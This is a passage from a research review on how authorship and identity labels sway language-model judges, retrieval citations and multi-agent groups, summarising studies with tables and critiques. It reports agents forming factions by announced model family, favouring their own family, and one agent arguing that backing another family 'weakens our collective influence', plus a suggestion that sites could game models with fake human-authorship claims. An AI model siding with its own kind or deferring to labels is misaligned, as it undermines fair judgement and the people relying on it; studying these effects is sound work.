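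A judge can also mention a label often without the label shifting its verdicts much. On the explanations, Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons and Gemma in 25%, yet swapping "Black" and "White" shifted their verdicts by only −3 and 0 points. Flips in opposite directions could cancel out in those figures, but there is no sign of a consistent preference. Gender labels shifted verdicts by −6 to +4 points across all the judges, and no judge ever mentioned them. Education and age had larger effects.

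All these judges date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Popov's three judges from 2026 also preferred human names, but by only about a tenth of a point out of ten. This smaller preference doesn't mean that newer judges react less, because a forced choice between two similar texts exaggerates small preferences, as the comparison of votes and ratings showed. Testing whether they do would require giving current judges the same forced choices.

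### Health answers, rated by people and by models

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, compared people and models on the same task. They took 150 health questions from an existing dataset, each with an answer by a health professional, and had GPT-4o write a second answer of similar length and format. Every answer could carry a human label or an AI label, whichever was true. Forty people, nearly all without a medical background, rated 12 answers each, and no one saw the same answer under both labels. The trust score is the average of ratings from 1 to 5 on items such as credibility, objectivity and usefulness. These are the people's averages:

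| Real source | Label: human | Label: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Health professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

The human label raised trust by 0.11 points for the professionals' answers and 0.14 for GPT-4o's. The real source had a larger effect, which favoured GPT-4o. People trusted its answers more than the professionals' by 0.25 points under the human label and 0.22 under the AI label. With truthful labels only, GPT-4o's lead would have been 3.78 − 3.67 = 0.11 points, about half as large, because the AI label offsets part of it.

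Sun and colleagues report a standardised effect of 0.39 for the label in their main text, but 0.23 in their table and appendix. The table is more consistent with the averages, since it gives the source a larger effect (0.35) than the label. The paper's statement that people "rely heavily on source labels" is stronger than its ratings support, because a difference of 0.13 on a five-point scale is real but modest.

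Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, rated the same answers. Like the people, all eight gave higher trust scores under the human label than under the AI label, and most of the differences were statistically significant. All eight also gave GPT-4o's answers higher trust scores than the professionals' answers, as the people did. The paper's text gives the direction of the models' label effects but not their size in points, so it doesn't show whether the labels affect models more strongly than people.

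When Sun and colleagues replaced the source with a meaningless placebo label, "[TAG]", the scores were closer to those under the human label than to those under the AI label. The effect therefore looks more like a penalty for AI than a bonus for humans. However, their study had no condition without a label, so the placebo itself may have changed the scores. In Chae and colleagues' study, the label "another language model" likewise lowered scores more than "your own" raised them.

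The exact wording of the human label is also unclear. It is "Human Authored" in the main text but "Human Professionals" in the technical set-up for the human study. If participants saw the second wording, the label implied expertise as well as human authorship, and the effects of the two can't be separated. The expert label's large effect on GPT-4o in *The Silent Judge* suggests that the difference in wording could matter.

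### What attention to a label can show

Sun and colleagues also looked for traces of the label effect inside the models. When a language model produces a word, it combines information from the earlier words in the prompt, and its attention weights determine how much each of them contributes at that step. The researchers had access to these weights in six open-weight models from the Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. They took the weights in the last layer at the moment when the model gave its rating, and calculated

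density = total attention on a region / number of tokens in the region

log ratio = log(density of the label / density of the answer)

A log ratio above zero means that the average token (a word or piece of a word) in the label gets more attention than the average token in the answer. The ratio was above zero for all the models and labels, and higher for the human label than for the AI label. Within a model family, this gap was larger in the bigger models.

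The models may still have paid more attention in total to the answer than to the label. For example, if a label of 10 tokens gets 5% of the attention and an answer of 200 tokens gets 40%, the densities are 0.5% and 0.2% per token. The log ratio is then log 2.5, or about 0.9, even though the answer got eight times as much attention in total. Dividing by length is necessary for a fair comparison of short and long regions, but it favours a short label that contains one important word.

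The attention weights also don't show that the label caused the rating, and Sun and colleagues call their internal measures correlates. The meaningless placebo label, "[TAG]", often drew the most attention of the three labels, while the AI label, which lowered the scores, drew less attention than the human label. So the amount of attention on a label is a poor guide to how much the label changes the score. By the last layer, a model has also mixed information between positions, so attention to the label's position may pick up information that came from elsewhere in the prompt.

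The attention results show that the model was still using the label's words when it produced its rating, and that it handled the two labels differently. To establish a cause, an experimenter would have to intervene, for instance by removing or moving the label's tokens in the model's input, and check whether the attention and the rating change together. Sun and colleagues suggest such tests for future work.

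An eye tracker recorded where the people in the study looked. They fixated more often on the label when it was "human" and more often on the answer when the label was "AI". Sun and colleagues think people examined the text more closely when the label gave them less reason to trust it. The models' attention showed a similar pattern, but the researchers don't claim that eye fixations and attention weights are the same kind of thing.

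Their other internal measure is uncertainty. Before a model writes its rating, it assigns a probability to each mark from 1 to 5, and the entropy of these probabilities measures how spread out they are:

E = −Σ p(y) log p(y), summed over the marks y = 1 to 5

Suppose a model gives mark 4 a probability of 80% and marks 3 and 5 10% each. The entropy is 0.64. If the probabilities for marks 3, 4 and 5 are instead 30%, 50% and 20%, the entropy is 1.03. The average mark only falls from 4.0 to 3.9, but a mark of 4 is much less certain. Across the models, entropy was generally higher under the AI label than under the human label, and entropy under the placebo was again close to that under the human label.

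Entropy describes the model's output but doesn't explain it. The higher entropy under the AI label may partly result from the lower scores, because scores near the top of a scale have less room to spread. A flatter distribution also makes a rating more likely to change between runs when the temperature is above zero, so the AI label may make scores less repeatable as well as lower.

Sun and colleagues also suggest that models may have learned this reaction from people. Developers train models to produce answers that people prefer, so if people mark down text with an AI label, models could learn to do the same. The similarity between people and models fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that models absorbed common opinions about AI from their training text. The study doesn't compare the same model before and after training on human preferences, which would help to tell the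 two explanations apart.

### Documents tagged as human or AI

A label can also affect which sources a model uses. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search engine finds documents for a question, and the model writes an answer that cites them. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (*Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, 2024) tagged each document [Human] or [LLM] and checked whether the model cited the right one. They used 500 questions from each of two datasets, and only one retrieved document per question contained the answer. Llama 3 rewrote the documents to produce machine-written versions with the same content.

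The cleanest comparison changes only the tags on the same human-written documents. The table shows the share of citations that pointed to the relevant document for questions from the Natural Questions dataset.

| Model | Relevant document [LLM], others [Human] | Relevant document [Human], others [LLM] |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 44.8% | 52.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.7% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4 | 65.8% | 69.1% |

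All three models cited more accurately when the relevant document was tagged as human-written, and reversing the tags shifted their citations towards documents that didn't contain the answer. The pattern was the same when the documents were actually machine-written. Abolghasemi and colleagues found no consistent effect when every document had the same tag, so the models seem to have reacted to the contrast between the tags.

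The tags could worsen the references, but they had little effect on the answers themselves. On the same human-written documents, GPT-4's answers included the correct answer 78.4% of the time with the human tag on the relevant document and 79.4% with the tags reversed. These models are old (the GPT-4 version is from March 2023), and the two smaller ones are weak by current standards, so the sizes of the effects are mainly of historical interest.

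Models tend to favour the content of machine-written text but also the label "human". The same judges showed both preferences on the health answers, which resolves the apparent contradiction with earlier studies, where models and search engines favoured machine-written text over human-written text. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) studies attribution bias in judgments of literary style by people and AI, and its title suggests that the bias favours the human label. Abolghasemi and colleagues point out that a website owner could exploit the label by adding a claim of human authorship to a page.

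Sun and colleagues expect disclosures of AI authorship to become more common because of transparency rules such as the EU's. If judges keep marking down text with these disclosures, authors who comply will get lower scores for the same work than authors who don't.

### A person from China

Germani and Spitale's *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) prompted Popov to include a file from "Chen". The figures here come from this preprint. The final version appeared in *Science Advances* in November 2025 as *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*.

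The researchers asked four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large) for the "right position to hold" on 24 topics, from face masks to Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model wrote 50 statements per topic, 4,800 in total. All four models then rated their agreement with every statement from 0 to 1 and gave a short explanation. They did this under ten conditions: with no source, or with the statement attributed to a person, a person from the US, France or China, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models by name and country. This produced 192,000 ratings.

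When no source was given, average agreement across the whole dataset was above 90% for every combination of judge and writer. The main exception was Taiwan, where DeepSeek's average agreement was 91.7% with its own statements but 56.3% with Grok's.

The next table shows how two of the labels changed agreement, in percentage points compared with the blind condition.

| Judge | "A person from China", international politics | A language model, all topics |
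|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 | −0.5 |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 | −0.3 |
| Mistral Large | −4.5 (not significant) | −0.9 |
| o3-mini | −2.6 | +0.6 |

DeepSeek, which a Chinese company developed, reacted most strongly to the Chinese label. Its agreement fell by an average of 6.2 points across all 24 topics. The drop averaged 24.4 points on the three international politics topics and about 3.6 points on the other 21. The three international politics topics therefore account for about half of the overall drop.

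The label's effect also varied across the three political topics. DeepSeek's agreement fell by 23.2 points on the war in Ukraine and rose by 1.2 on the war in Gaza. The average change across the three was −24.4 points, so agreement on Taiwan must have fallen by about 51. UZH reports a reduction of "up to 75 percent" on such topics, which is an extreme case rather than the label's typical effect.

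DeepSeek sometimes cited the label as the reason for its rating, which neither judge in *The Silent Judge* did. It rated one statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and at 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. A statement defending a free press fell from 95% to 20% in the same way, and a pro-Ukrainian one fell from 95% to 15%.

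Germani and Spitale suggest that this happens because the judge rates how well a statement fits the views expected of a person from that country, and they argue that it is not xenophobia. For example, Grok 2 rated a statement in favour of universal public healthcare at 95% from "a person" and at 0% from "a person from the USA", because it didn't match the American system. Environmental topics, on which a Chinese author has no obvious position to contradict, showed no visible bias.

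The explanation doesn't cover everything, since agreement also fell for Chinese authors on public health and COVID-19 policies, where the expected national view is less clear. Germani and Spitale consider a second cause, that developers trained the models to follow official positions on sensitive topics. When DeepSeek read one of Grok's statements on Taiwan under its own name and country, its agreement fell from 50% to 0%, and in its reasoning it weighed the quality of the argument against the Chinese government's position. A direct test would use matched statements for and against the position that a judge associates with each country. If the judge only checks whether a statement fits the author's nationality, its agreement with a statement that follows Beijing's line should rise when it is attributed to a Chinese author.

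The judges here rated agreement, which is hard to compare with marks for quality because a judge could disagree with a statement and still find it well written. The prompt also didn't specify whether the judge should give its own view or assess whether the statement suits its author. This wording may explain why a nationality label had such large effects here, while Popov's judges, who marked writing quality, barely distinguished "Chen" from "Sergey" on average. A surname in a filename is also a weaker signal than an explicit nationality, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

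The label "language model" had a much smaller effect. It lowered three judges' agreement by less than one point out of a hundred and raised o3-mini's by 0.60 points. Spitale says in the UZH summary that the result "suggests a built-in distrust of machine-generated content", but the same three judges also agreed slightly less when the author was given as "a person", and o3-mini agreed 0.67 points more. With 4,800 ratings per judge and condition, even a difference of a third of a point is statistically significant. However, the 4,800 statements cover only 24 topics, so they are weaker evidence about other topics than their number suggests.

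Three of the four judges also agreed less with statements when they were named as the author than when no author was named, while o3-mini agreed slightly more. The result could reverse on single topics. Mistral's agreement with statements on the origin of COVID-19 was 98.3% when they were attributed to Mistral and about 95% when they were attributed to one of the other three models. These labels gave a model's name and country together, so they don't test the same thing as labelling a statement "your own".

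### Institutions and status

In peer review, the most common label of this kind is the author's institution. A well-known university may raise a paper's score even though the text is the same. Popov cites Marco Rospocher's *Author metadata affects large language model scores in scientific peer review* (2026). *Need or Reputation?* (2026) examines region, national income and academic status in decisions where a model acts as gatekeeper. It cites a 2024 article by von Wedel and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA* on affiliation bias in a model's reviews of abstracts.

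Small shifts in a score can matter when acceptance depends on a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores follow a normal distribution and a conference accepts papers that score more than one standard deviation above the mean, which is 15.9% of them. If a famous institution's name adds 0.2 standard deviations to a paper's score, papers of the same quality from that institution have an acceptance rate of 21.2%, a third higher. Most individual decisions stay the same, and the reviews would not show the cause if the judges didn't mention the label, as they usually didn't in the studies by Marioriyad and colleagues.

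Their education labels are the nearest measured equivalent to a university's name, though much cruder. "Educated" beat "uneducated" by between 8 and 74 points on the stories. Few submission forms describe an author as uneducated, and a model may treat the word as criticism of the text as well as a fact about the writer. The names of two universities of different rank would probably produce a smaller effect.

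An author's institution can also be evidence of a paper's quality, just as a model's name can be evidence of the quality of code. But a journal usually wants the reviewer to assess the paper. Editors can take the author's record into account themselves, so the institution counts twice if the reviewer also considers it.

### Authority about the author and authority inside the text

An expert label, such as "A cardiologist wrote this answer", describes the author, whereas an appeal to experts, such as "According to the World Health Organization, adults should take less salt", is part of the answer. In the formula from the beginning, E ← P(x ⊕ C), the label belongs to the context C and the appeal to the work x. Adding an appeal to experts changes the work, so any resulting change in the verdict is not a label effect.

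The distinction between citations and claims about the author matters for fairness, because a good citation can make an answer better. A judge should reward an answer that supports its claim with a real source, which the judge can in principle look up. An invented citation should lower the score. A claim about the author is true or false regardless of what the text says, so the judge can't check it there. Sun and colleagues list *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) among the studies that found judges swayed by authority cues, but results for citations don't automatically carry over to claims about the author, or the reverse. The comment "correct code", which misled Moon and colleagues' judges, was inside the work, like a citation, but gave no source.

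An experimenter could test expert labels and citations together by showing the judge each answer with or without an expert label, and with a real citation, an invented one or none. Comparing answers with and without the label would give the label effect, and comparing real with invented citations would show whether the judge distinguishes between them. The design would also show whether the expert label makes the judge more lenient towards invented citations, an interaction that separate experiments can't detect.

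Some texts include claims about their author, such as an answer that opens with "As a cardiologist, I see this every week." Removing the author field from the prompt leaves that sentence in place, and deleting the sentence changes the text that the judge is supposed to assess.

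## Groups of agents that can see each other's model family

So far, this report has covered a single model judging labeled work. Many systems now put several language models, usually called agents, in a group where they exchange messages and make decisions together. The software often shows each agent which models the others are, sometimes only because a developer left the names in the message headers. These names can affect how much weight an agent gives to each of the others' messages.

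In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) changed only what agents were told about each other's model family and recorded how the groups behaved. They used five open-weight families: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. Groups of 9 agents mixed three families, groups of 12 mixed four, and groups of 25 mixed all five. Half of the set-ups were balanced, such as three agents from each of three families, and in the other half one family had more members than the rest.

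### Leader Election and Exclusion

In each round of Leader Election, every agent votes for a member to represent the group, then sends its vote and a short message to two members of its choice. The group succeeds if one candidate gets at least three quarters of the votes (7 of 9, 9 of 12 or 19 of 25) within 20 rounds.

In Exclusion, the agents vote on whom to remove. A member leaves when about two thirds of the votes are against it, and the group succeeds once it has shrunk to the size of its smallest family. The limit is again 20 rounds, or 30 for groups of 25. In both games the agents win or lose together, and the rules don't reward supporting one's own family.

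The researchers ran each set-up 50 times in each of these conditions:

- Unlabelled: the prompt calls the agent "an agent" and lists its colleagues by number.
- Labelled: the prompt states the agent's real family and puts each colleague's real family beside its number.
- Mislabelled: the families are shuffled, so every agent gets a false one, and its colleagues see the same false one.
- Colours: words such as "teal" and "coral" replace the family names, in both a labelled and a mislabelled version.

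### Finding factions in the votes

To look for factions, Del Giudice and colleagues turn each run into an agreement graph, a network with arrows from senders to receivers. An arrow's weight is the fraction of times the receiver's next vote matches the vote it was sent. If agent 1 sends its vote to agent 4 in five rounds, and agent 4 votes the same way in the next round three times, the arrow from 1 to 4 has a weight of 3/5, or 0.6.

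An algorithm then searches the network for communities, which are clusters of agents that agree with each other more than with everyone else. This step uses the number of matches (three and one in the example) but not the labels.

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how well these communities line up with the labels. Mutual information is the amount that an agent's community reveals about its label. Random clusters would also reveal a little, so the adjustment removes what chance alone would produce:

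AMI = (observed overlap − overlap expected by chance) / (largest possible overlap − overlap expected by chance)

AMI is 1 if the communities match the label groups exactly and about 0 if the two are unrelated. It can fall slightly below 0.

The researchers also divide the average arrow weight between agents with the same label by the average between agents with different labels. If agents 1 and 4 share a label and agent 7 has another, the ratio in the example is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. Pairs that never exchanged a message count as zero, so the ratio rises both when agents agree more with their own group and when they write mostly to it. A setup counts as factional only if it passes four statistical tests, two for each measure.

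### Factions follow the announced family

Factions formed in all 24 experiments that labelled agents with family names, whether correct or not, and in none of the 12 without labels. The table shows the AMI for the balanced groups.

| Condition | Communities compared with | Leader Election, 9 / 12 / 25 agents | Exclusion, 9 / 12 / 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled | Real families | 0.08 / 0.06 / 0.03 | 0.04 / 0.05 / 0.04 |
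| Labelled | Real families | 0.53 / 0.31 / 0.28 | 0.76 / 0.62 / 0.61 |
| Mislabelled | Announced families | 0.35 / 0.23 / 0.24 | 0.69 / 0.58 / 0.59 |
| Mislabelled | Real families | 0.10 / 0.04 / 0.07 | 0.13 / 0.03 / 0.05 |
| Mislabelled colours | Announced colours | 0.28 / 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.95 / 0.75 / 0.84 |

When the labels were false, the communities matched the announced families and hardly matched the real ones. The match with the real families passed the tests in only two of the mislabelled experiments, both with families of 4, 3 and 2 agents. With those sizes, giving every agent a false label means giving all the members of at least one family the same label, so the real and announced families partly coincide.

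Colour labels also produced factions in every experiment. These factions were somewhat weaker than those around shuffled family names in Leader Election, and stronger in Exclusion. A colour has no reputation, so an agent doesn't need an opinion of a brand to side with those who share its label.

In groups of 12, no message mentioned a model family when the agents were unlabelled, but about 60% of Leader Election messages did when they were labelled. One agent, a Qwen model whose prompt said it was GPT, wrote, "As a fellow Gpt agent, supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence."

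The agents were also poor at noticing a false label. The researchers used the prompt from the games to ask the models which family they belonged to. Without a label, the models named their own family in 35% of answers. With a false label, they repeated it in 78% of answers and named their real family in 11%.

Factions also formed in groups without Gemma, though they were weaker, so the result doesn't depend on that one family. Using the same sampling settings for every model made little difference.

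Del Giudice and colleagues call the games "no-stakes", but some details may encourage factions. According to the Leader Election prompt, the leader will be the group's only direct channel to humans, and an agent could see that role as worth winning for its family. In Exclusion, a balanced group of nine wins when three agents remain, which is exactly the size of one family. The agents must agree on whom to remove, and "everyone who isn't in our family" is an easy rule to find once the labels are visible. This might be why the factions in Exclusion were so much stronger.

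### Questions with a correct answer

Leader Election has no correct outcome, so the researchers repeated it with GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions that experts usually answer correctly and most other people don't. Each agent gave an answer along with its vote, and the group adopted the elected leader's answer.

Factions formed again. In the balanced groups, the AMI was 0.02 without labels, 0.35 to 0.40 with true labels and 0.30 to 0.31 with false ones. Agents therefore still favoured their own label when they chose a leader, even though there was a correct answer.

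One run shows how this can lead to a wrong answer. A Qwen agent had the correct answer, B, but voted for another Qwen agent that had answered C, reasoning that "Qwen models are usually reliable". In the next round, the two Qwen agents it had contacted both gave it C as their answer, and it switched to C. Seven of the nine agents later elected the agent it had voted for, and the group got the question wrong. The agent justified its vote by Qwen's quality, so when agents see real family names, their votes may reflect beliefs about the brand as well as loyalty to a shared label.

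### Separating the label from the writing style

Agents might also agree more readily with messages in their own family's style, just as judges might favour familiar text. The mislabelled condition is evidence against this, because it changes the label while the style remains that of the real model. Del Giudice and colleagues also measured the effects of style and label separately, using the probabilities that each agent's model assigns to text.

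To compare style, the researchers calculated the log-probability per character of one agent's message under another agent's model. Messages from the same family averaged at most 0.07 natural-log units higher than messages from other families, which makes each character about 7% more probable. This difference appeared in all three conditions and followed the agents' real families.

To measure the effect of the label, the researchers took the actual prompt an agent had received just before voting and calculated the probability its model assigned to each colleague's previous vote, as a measure of how ready the agent was to adopt that vote. The difference between colleagues from the agent's own model family and the others was very small without labels and larger with them. When the labels were false, the difference followed the families named on the labels.

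The researchers argue that the style difference is too small to explain the factions. This is the weaker part of their case, because 0.07 per character adds up over a long message and the two scores use different units. The better argument is that the unlabelled groups had the same style difference but formed no factions.

The families also differed in ways the averages don't show. In balanced Exclusion groups of 12 with true labels, GPT-OSS was slightly less likely to adopt votes from its own family (−0.074), but with false labels it favoured its announced family (+0.131).

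### The cost in rounds, tokens and success

The next table compares groups without labels to groups with true labels. For GPQA-Diamond, success means the group elected a leader with the correct answer.

| Task | Agents | Success | Rounds | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% → 96% | 6.9 → 9.8 | 91,000 → 161,000 |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% → 86% | 7.2 → 10.5 | 114,000 → 208,000 |
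| Leader Election | 25 | 99% → 84% | 7.9 → 10.9 | 216,000 → 403,000 |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% → 89% | 12.0 → 13.9 | 166,000 → 227,000 |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% → 50% | 17.3 → 18.8 | 219,000 → 295,000 |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% → 0% | 29.9 → 30.0 | 623,000 → 711,000 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 9 | 82% → 75% | 8.4 → 11.0 | 316,000 → 346,000 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 12 | 72% → 64% | 12.6 → 14.5 | 395,000 → 430,000 |

In the headline figures, success falls from 96% to 81%, rounds rise by 30% and tokens by 55%. The success figures match the average of the five game rows without the 25-agent Exclusion groups, which almost always failed anyway. Much of the fall comes from Exclusion with 12 agents. If that row is also left out, success falls from 99.5% to about 89%.

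Rounds and success partly measure the same thing, because a failed run counts as using every round. For a developer, the most useful figure may be tokens per successful run, which rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.2 in Leader Election and 1.5 to 2.2 in Exclusion.

False labels also slowed groups down, but in the smaller Leader Election groups they did so less than true labels. With nine agents, the game took 8.3 rounds with false labels and 9.8 with true ones. This may be because factions were weaker with false labels.

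On GPQA-Diamond, the labels increased the token count by only about 10%, and the success rate fell by about 7 or 8 percentage points. Groups failed if they answered wrongly or never elected a leader, so this drop doesn't measure how often the labels led a group to a wrong answer.

All the agents were open-weight models of moderate size that communicated only in text. Del Giudice and colleagues designed both games themselves, and the GPQA-Diamond test used the rules of Leader Election. It is therefore unclear how much the labels would hurt the performance of a group of larger models dividing up work on, for example, a software project.

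### Debates with "self" and "peer" tags

An agent can also react to a label that only distinguishes its own answer from another agent's. Choi, Zhu and Li (*When Identity Skews Debate*, 2025) studied this in multi-agent debate, where several agents answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and take a majority vote. A standard debate prompt shows the agent "your most recent opinion" followed by the opinions of "other agents".

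Their experiments used groups of five copies of the same model, and each copy saw one colleague's answer. Choi and colleagues looked only at cases where the two answers differed, and defined two rates:

- Conformity is how often the agent switches to its colleague's previous answer.
- Obstinacy is how often it repeats its own previous answer.

The conformity and obstinacy rates can add up to less than 1 because the agent may switch to a third answer. The gap, conformity minus obstinacy, is positive if the agent follows its colleague more often than it sticks to its own answer, and negative if it does the opposite.

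A positive gap alone doesn't prove that the tags had an effect. An agent might give up its answer because it already found its colleague's more plausible. Choi and colleagues therefore use a model in which an agent has a certain amount of belief in each possible answer. When it reads an answer, it adds a weight to its belief in that answer, and this weight can depend on whether the tag marks the answer as its own or a colleague's. The agent then picks its next answer at random, in proportion to the totals:

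conformity = (b_peer + w_peer) / S

obstinacy = (b_own + w_own) / S

gap = (b_peer − b_own) / S + (w_peer − w_own) / S

Here b_peer and b_own are the agent's earlier beliefs in the colleague's answer and in its own, w_peer and w_own are the weights, and S is the sum of all the beliefs after the update. The belief difference is the part of the gap that contains b, and the identity bias is the part that contains w.

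Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent answered A and its colleague answered B. The agent has a belief of 4 in A, 2 in B and 1 in C. It gives its own answer a weight of 1 and its colleague's a weight of 4, so S = 7 + 5 = 12. Then

conformity = (2 + 4) / 12 = 0.50

obstinacy = (4 + 1) / 12 ≈ 0.42

gap ≈ +0.08

The belief difference is (2 − 4) / 12 ≈ −0.17, and the identity bias is (4 − 1) / 12 = +0.25. The agent found its own answer twice as plausible as its colleague's, but it is more likely to end up with the colleague's answer.

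Without tags, the agent can't tell whose answer is whose, so it should weight them equally. If each gets 2.5, S stays at 12 and the gap is −0.17. The identity bias coefficient is the gap with tags minus the gap without them, here 0.08 + 0.17 = 0.25, which equals the identity bias. The match is exact only if removing the tags leaves the total weight unchanged. If each answer had a weight of 1 without tags, the gap would be −0.22 and the coefficient about 0.31. In a group of identical agents, this error should be small on average, because each agent is equally likely to be on either side of a disagreement, so the belief differences cancel out.

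### Removing the tags

Choi and colleagues compared the standard prompt, which identifies the model's own answer and its colleague's, with one that labels them "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2" in random order. For each prompt, they calculated the gap between how often a model switched to its colleague's answer in disagreements and how often it kept its own. The identity bias coefficient is the standard prompt's gap minus the anonymous prompt's. It was largest, at 0.584, for Qwen2.5-32B on the Professional Medicine questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. With the standard prompt, the model switched in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own answer in 19.2%, a gap of 0.608. With the anonymous prompt, the rates were 51.2% and 48.8%, a gap of 0.024.

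The coefficient was usually smaller for the other models and tasks. GPQA is the question set from the previous experiment, HellaSwag is a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Model | GPQA | MMLU medicine | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.098 | +0.307 | +0.252 | +0.080 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.087 | −0.015 | +0.100 | −0.145 |
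| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.331 | +0.408 | +0.539 | +0.220 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.262 | +0.584 | +0.311 | +0.092 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.076 | +0.200 | +0.249 | +0.079 |

Of the 20 coefficients, 18 are positive, so the tags mostly pushed agents towards their colleague's answer. Mistral on the maths problems is the only clear exception, since the other negative coefficient, −0.015, is close to zero.

Removing the tags didn't always bring the gap to zero, though Choi and colleagues describe it as eliminating identity bias. Llama's gap on the medicine questions went from +0.151 to −0.157, so the model followed its colleague too much with tags and kept to its own answer too much, by a similar amount, without them. Mistral's gap on the maths problems was still −0.157 after the tags were removed. Under the researchers' theory, both gaps should then be near zero.

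The two prompts also differ in order and wording, not only in the tags. In the standard prompt, the agent's own answer always comes first and the colleague's comes last, so the instruction to "consider these agents' opinions" refers most naturally to the colleague's opinion alone. In the anonymous prompt, the order is random and the instruction covers both answers. Part of the coefficient may therefore reflect these differences. An experimenter could test this by keeping the standard prompt and swapping the answers, so that the agent sees its colleague's answer presented as its own.

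Removing the tags made agents less likely to give up correct answers. On medical questions, the rate at which Qwen2.5-32B abandoned a correct answer for another agent's wrong one fell by 64.3%, while the rate at which it corrected a wrong answer fell by only 14.9%. Even so, group accuracy hardly changed across the benchmarks. Choi and colleagues prove that, in their mathematical model, hiding the source can't systematically improve accuracy as long as all agents draw their answers from the same distribution, because it adds no new evidence.

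The bias grew in the second round of debate, when agents were revising answers that the tags had already influenced. The effect of group size is less clear. According to the main text, the bias can compound with more colleagues, but in the appendix's experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the coefficient was lower with four disagreeing colleagues than with one.

In another test, the agents were still copies of one model but had different roles, such as doctor or programmer. The coefficients were somewhat lower. On medical questions, agents followed the "doctor" 52% of the time and a generic "assistant" 64% of the time. Both roles were right about 80% of the time, so the agents had no good reason to prefer the doctor.

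These models are small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and all but GPT-OSS-20B date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

In both studies, labels that reveal nothing about quality, such as a colour or the word "other" in a group of identical models, changed what agents did. The agents in the group games sided with colleagues who shared their label, while the debating agents mostly gave up their own answers for someone else's. Chae and colleagues' judges gave higher marks to work labelled "your own".

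The same model can show all of these results, because the source of a text matters for different reasons when an agent is marking it, choosing a representative, or updating its own answer after reading another agent's. A developer therefore can't infer from a model's marks as a judge whether it will defer to other agents in a debate.

### Wrong majorities with a group label

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, combined group labels with peer pressure. Twelve open-weight models answered questions after seeing the same wrong answer from seven other participants. Each model's prompt assigned it to a group and labelled the others as members of that group or of another one. When the groups were model families or "AI" and "human", the model was assigned to its real group, while colour groups were arbitrary. The table shows how often the models gave up their own answer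 for the wrong one. Without group labels, they did so 13.3% of the time.

| Groups | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Own family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |

A majority from the model's own group influenced it slightly more than an unlabelled majority did, and a majority from another group usually influenced it much less. The increase for the model's own family and the decrease for humans weren't statistically significant. As in the group games, an arbitrary colour label was enough to produce a difference, and here it produced the largest drop in influence.

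In the experiments on essays and health answers, judges mostly preferred text labelled "human" to text labelled "AI", but Soffer and colleagues' models followed AI participants more than human ones. Their prompt told the model that it was an AI and that some of the other participants were "like you", which may have made it treat the labels as marking its own group and another group.

Discounting the other group looks useful here only because the majority was always wrong. A model that ignored a correct majority because of its colour would lose accuracy. Adding a dissenting colleague with the correct answer didn't help much. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the dissenter from the other, the models followed the majority more often (21.4% of the time) than when nobody dissented (16.7%).

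Asking the models to reason before answering halved the unlabelled rate to 6.7% and removed most of the label effects. When nobody dissented, only small colour effects remained. A correct dissenter from a model's own group still made the model less likely to follow a wrong majority from the other group. But the agents in the group games also reasoned, often at great length, and still formed factions, even on GPQA-Diamond. Reasoning may reduce the effect of labels on an agent's answer more than on its choice of whom to support.

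### When helping one's group costs something

In the group games, agents never had to give anything up for their group. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) tested whether they would, using fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models that shared out points in small societies with arbitrary group labels. A label alone had a large effect only when agents gave up nothing by giving points to others. Once agents could keep points for themselves, the effect collapsed in every model that had shown it.

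Agents also responded to how they saw others behave. When the researchers scripted a history in which groups treated each other equally, favouritism fell to nearly zero. When an agent saw its own group favour the other side, it did so too. This influence may have strengthened the factions in the group games, where a message such as the appeal to "a fellow Gpt agent" shows the others that members of this group support one another. An experimenter could test this by removing such messages and leaving the labels in place.

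### Partners with a known model

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, observed how larger, commercial models treated a partner whose model they knew. They define welfare regard as acting as though the partner could benefit or come to harm. In one of seven settings, an agent has filled a shared queue for computing time, and another agent can't start work unless the first gives up some slots. In another, an agent manages a second agent that has received hostile comments on its code, and the researchers record whether the manager comforts it.

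Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated partners from their own family better than others, while Grok 4.3 treated other Grok agents worse. Averaged over the settings, a model's rate of such behaviour differed by up to 13 percentage points between its own family and others. Within a single setting, one model's rate could vary by up to 75 points depending on the partner. When its partner was also Claude, Claude acknowledged a bias 10% of the time, denied one 3% of the time and mostly didn't mention the partner's identity.

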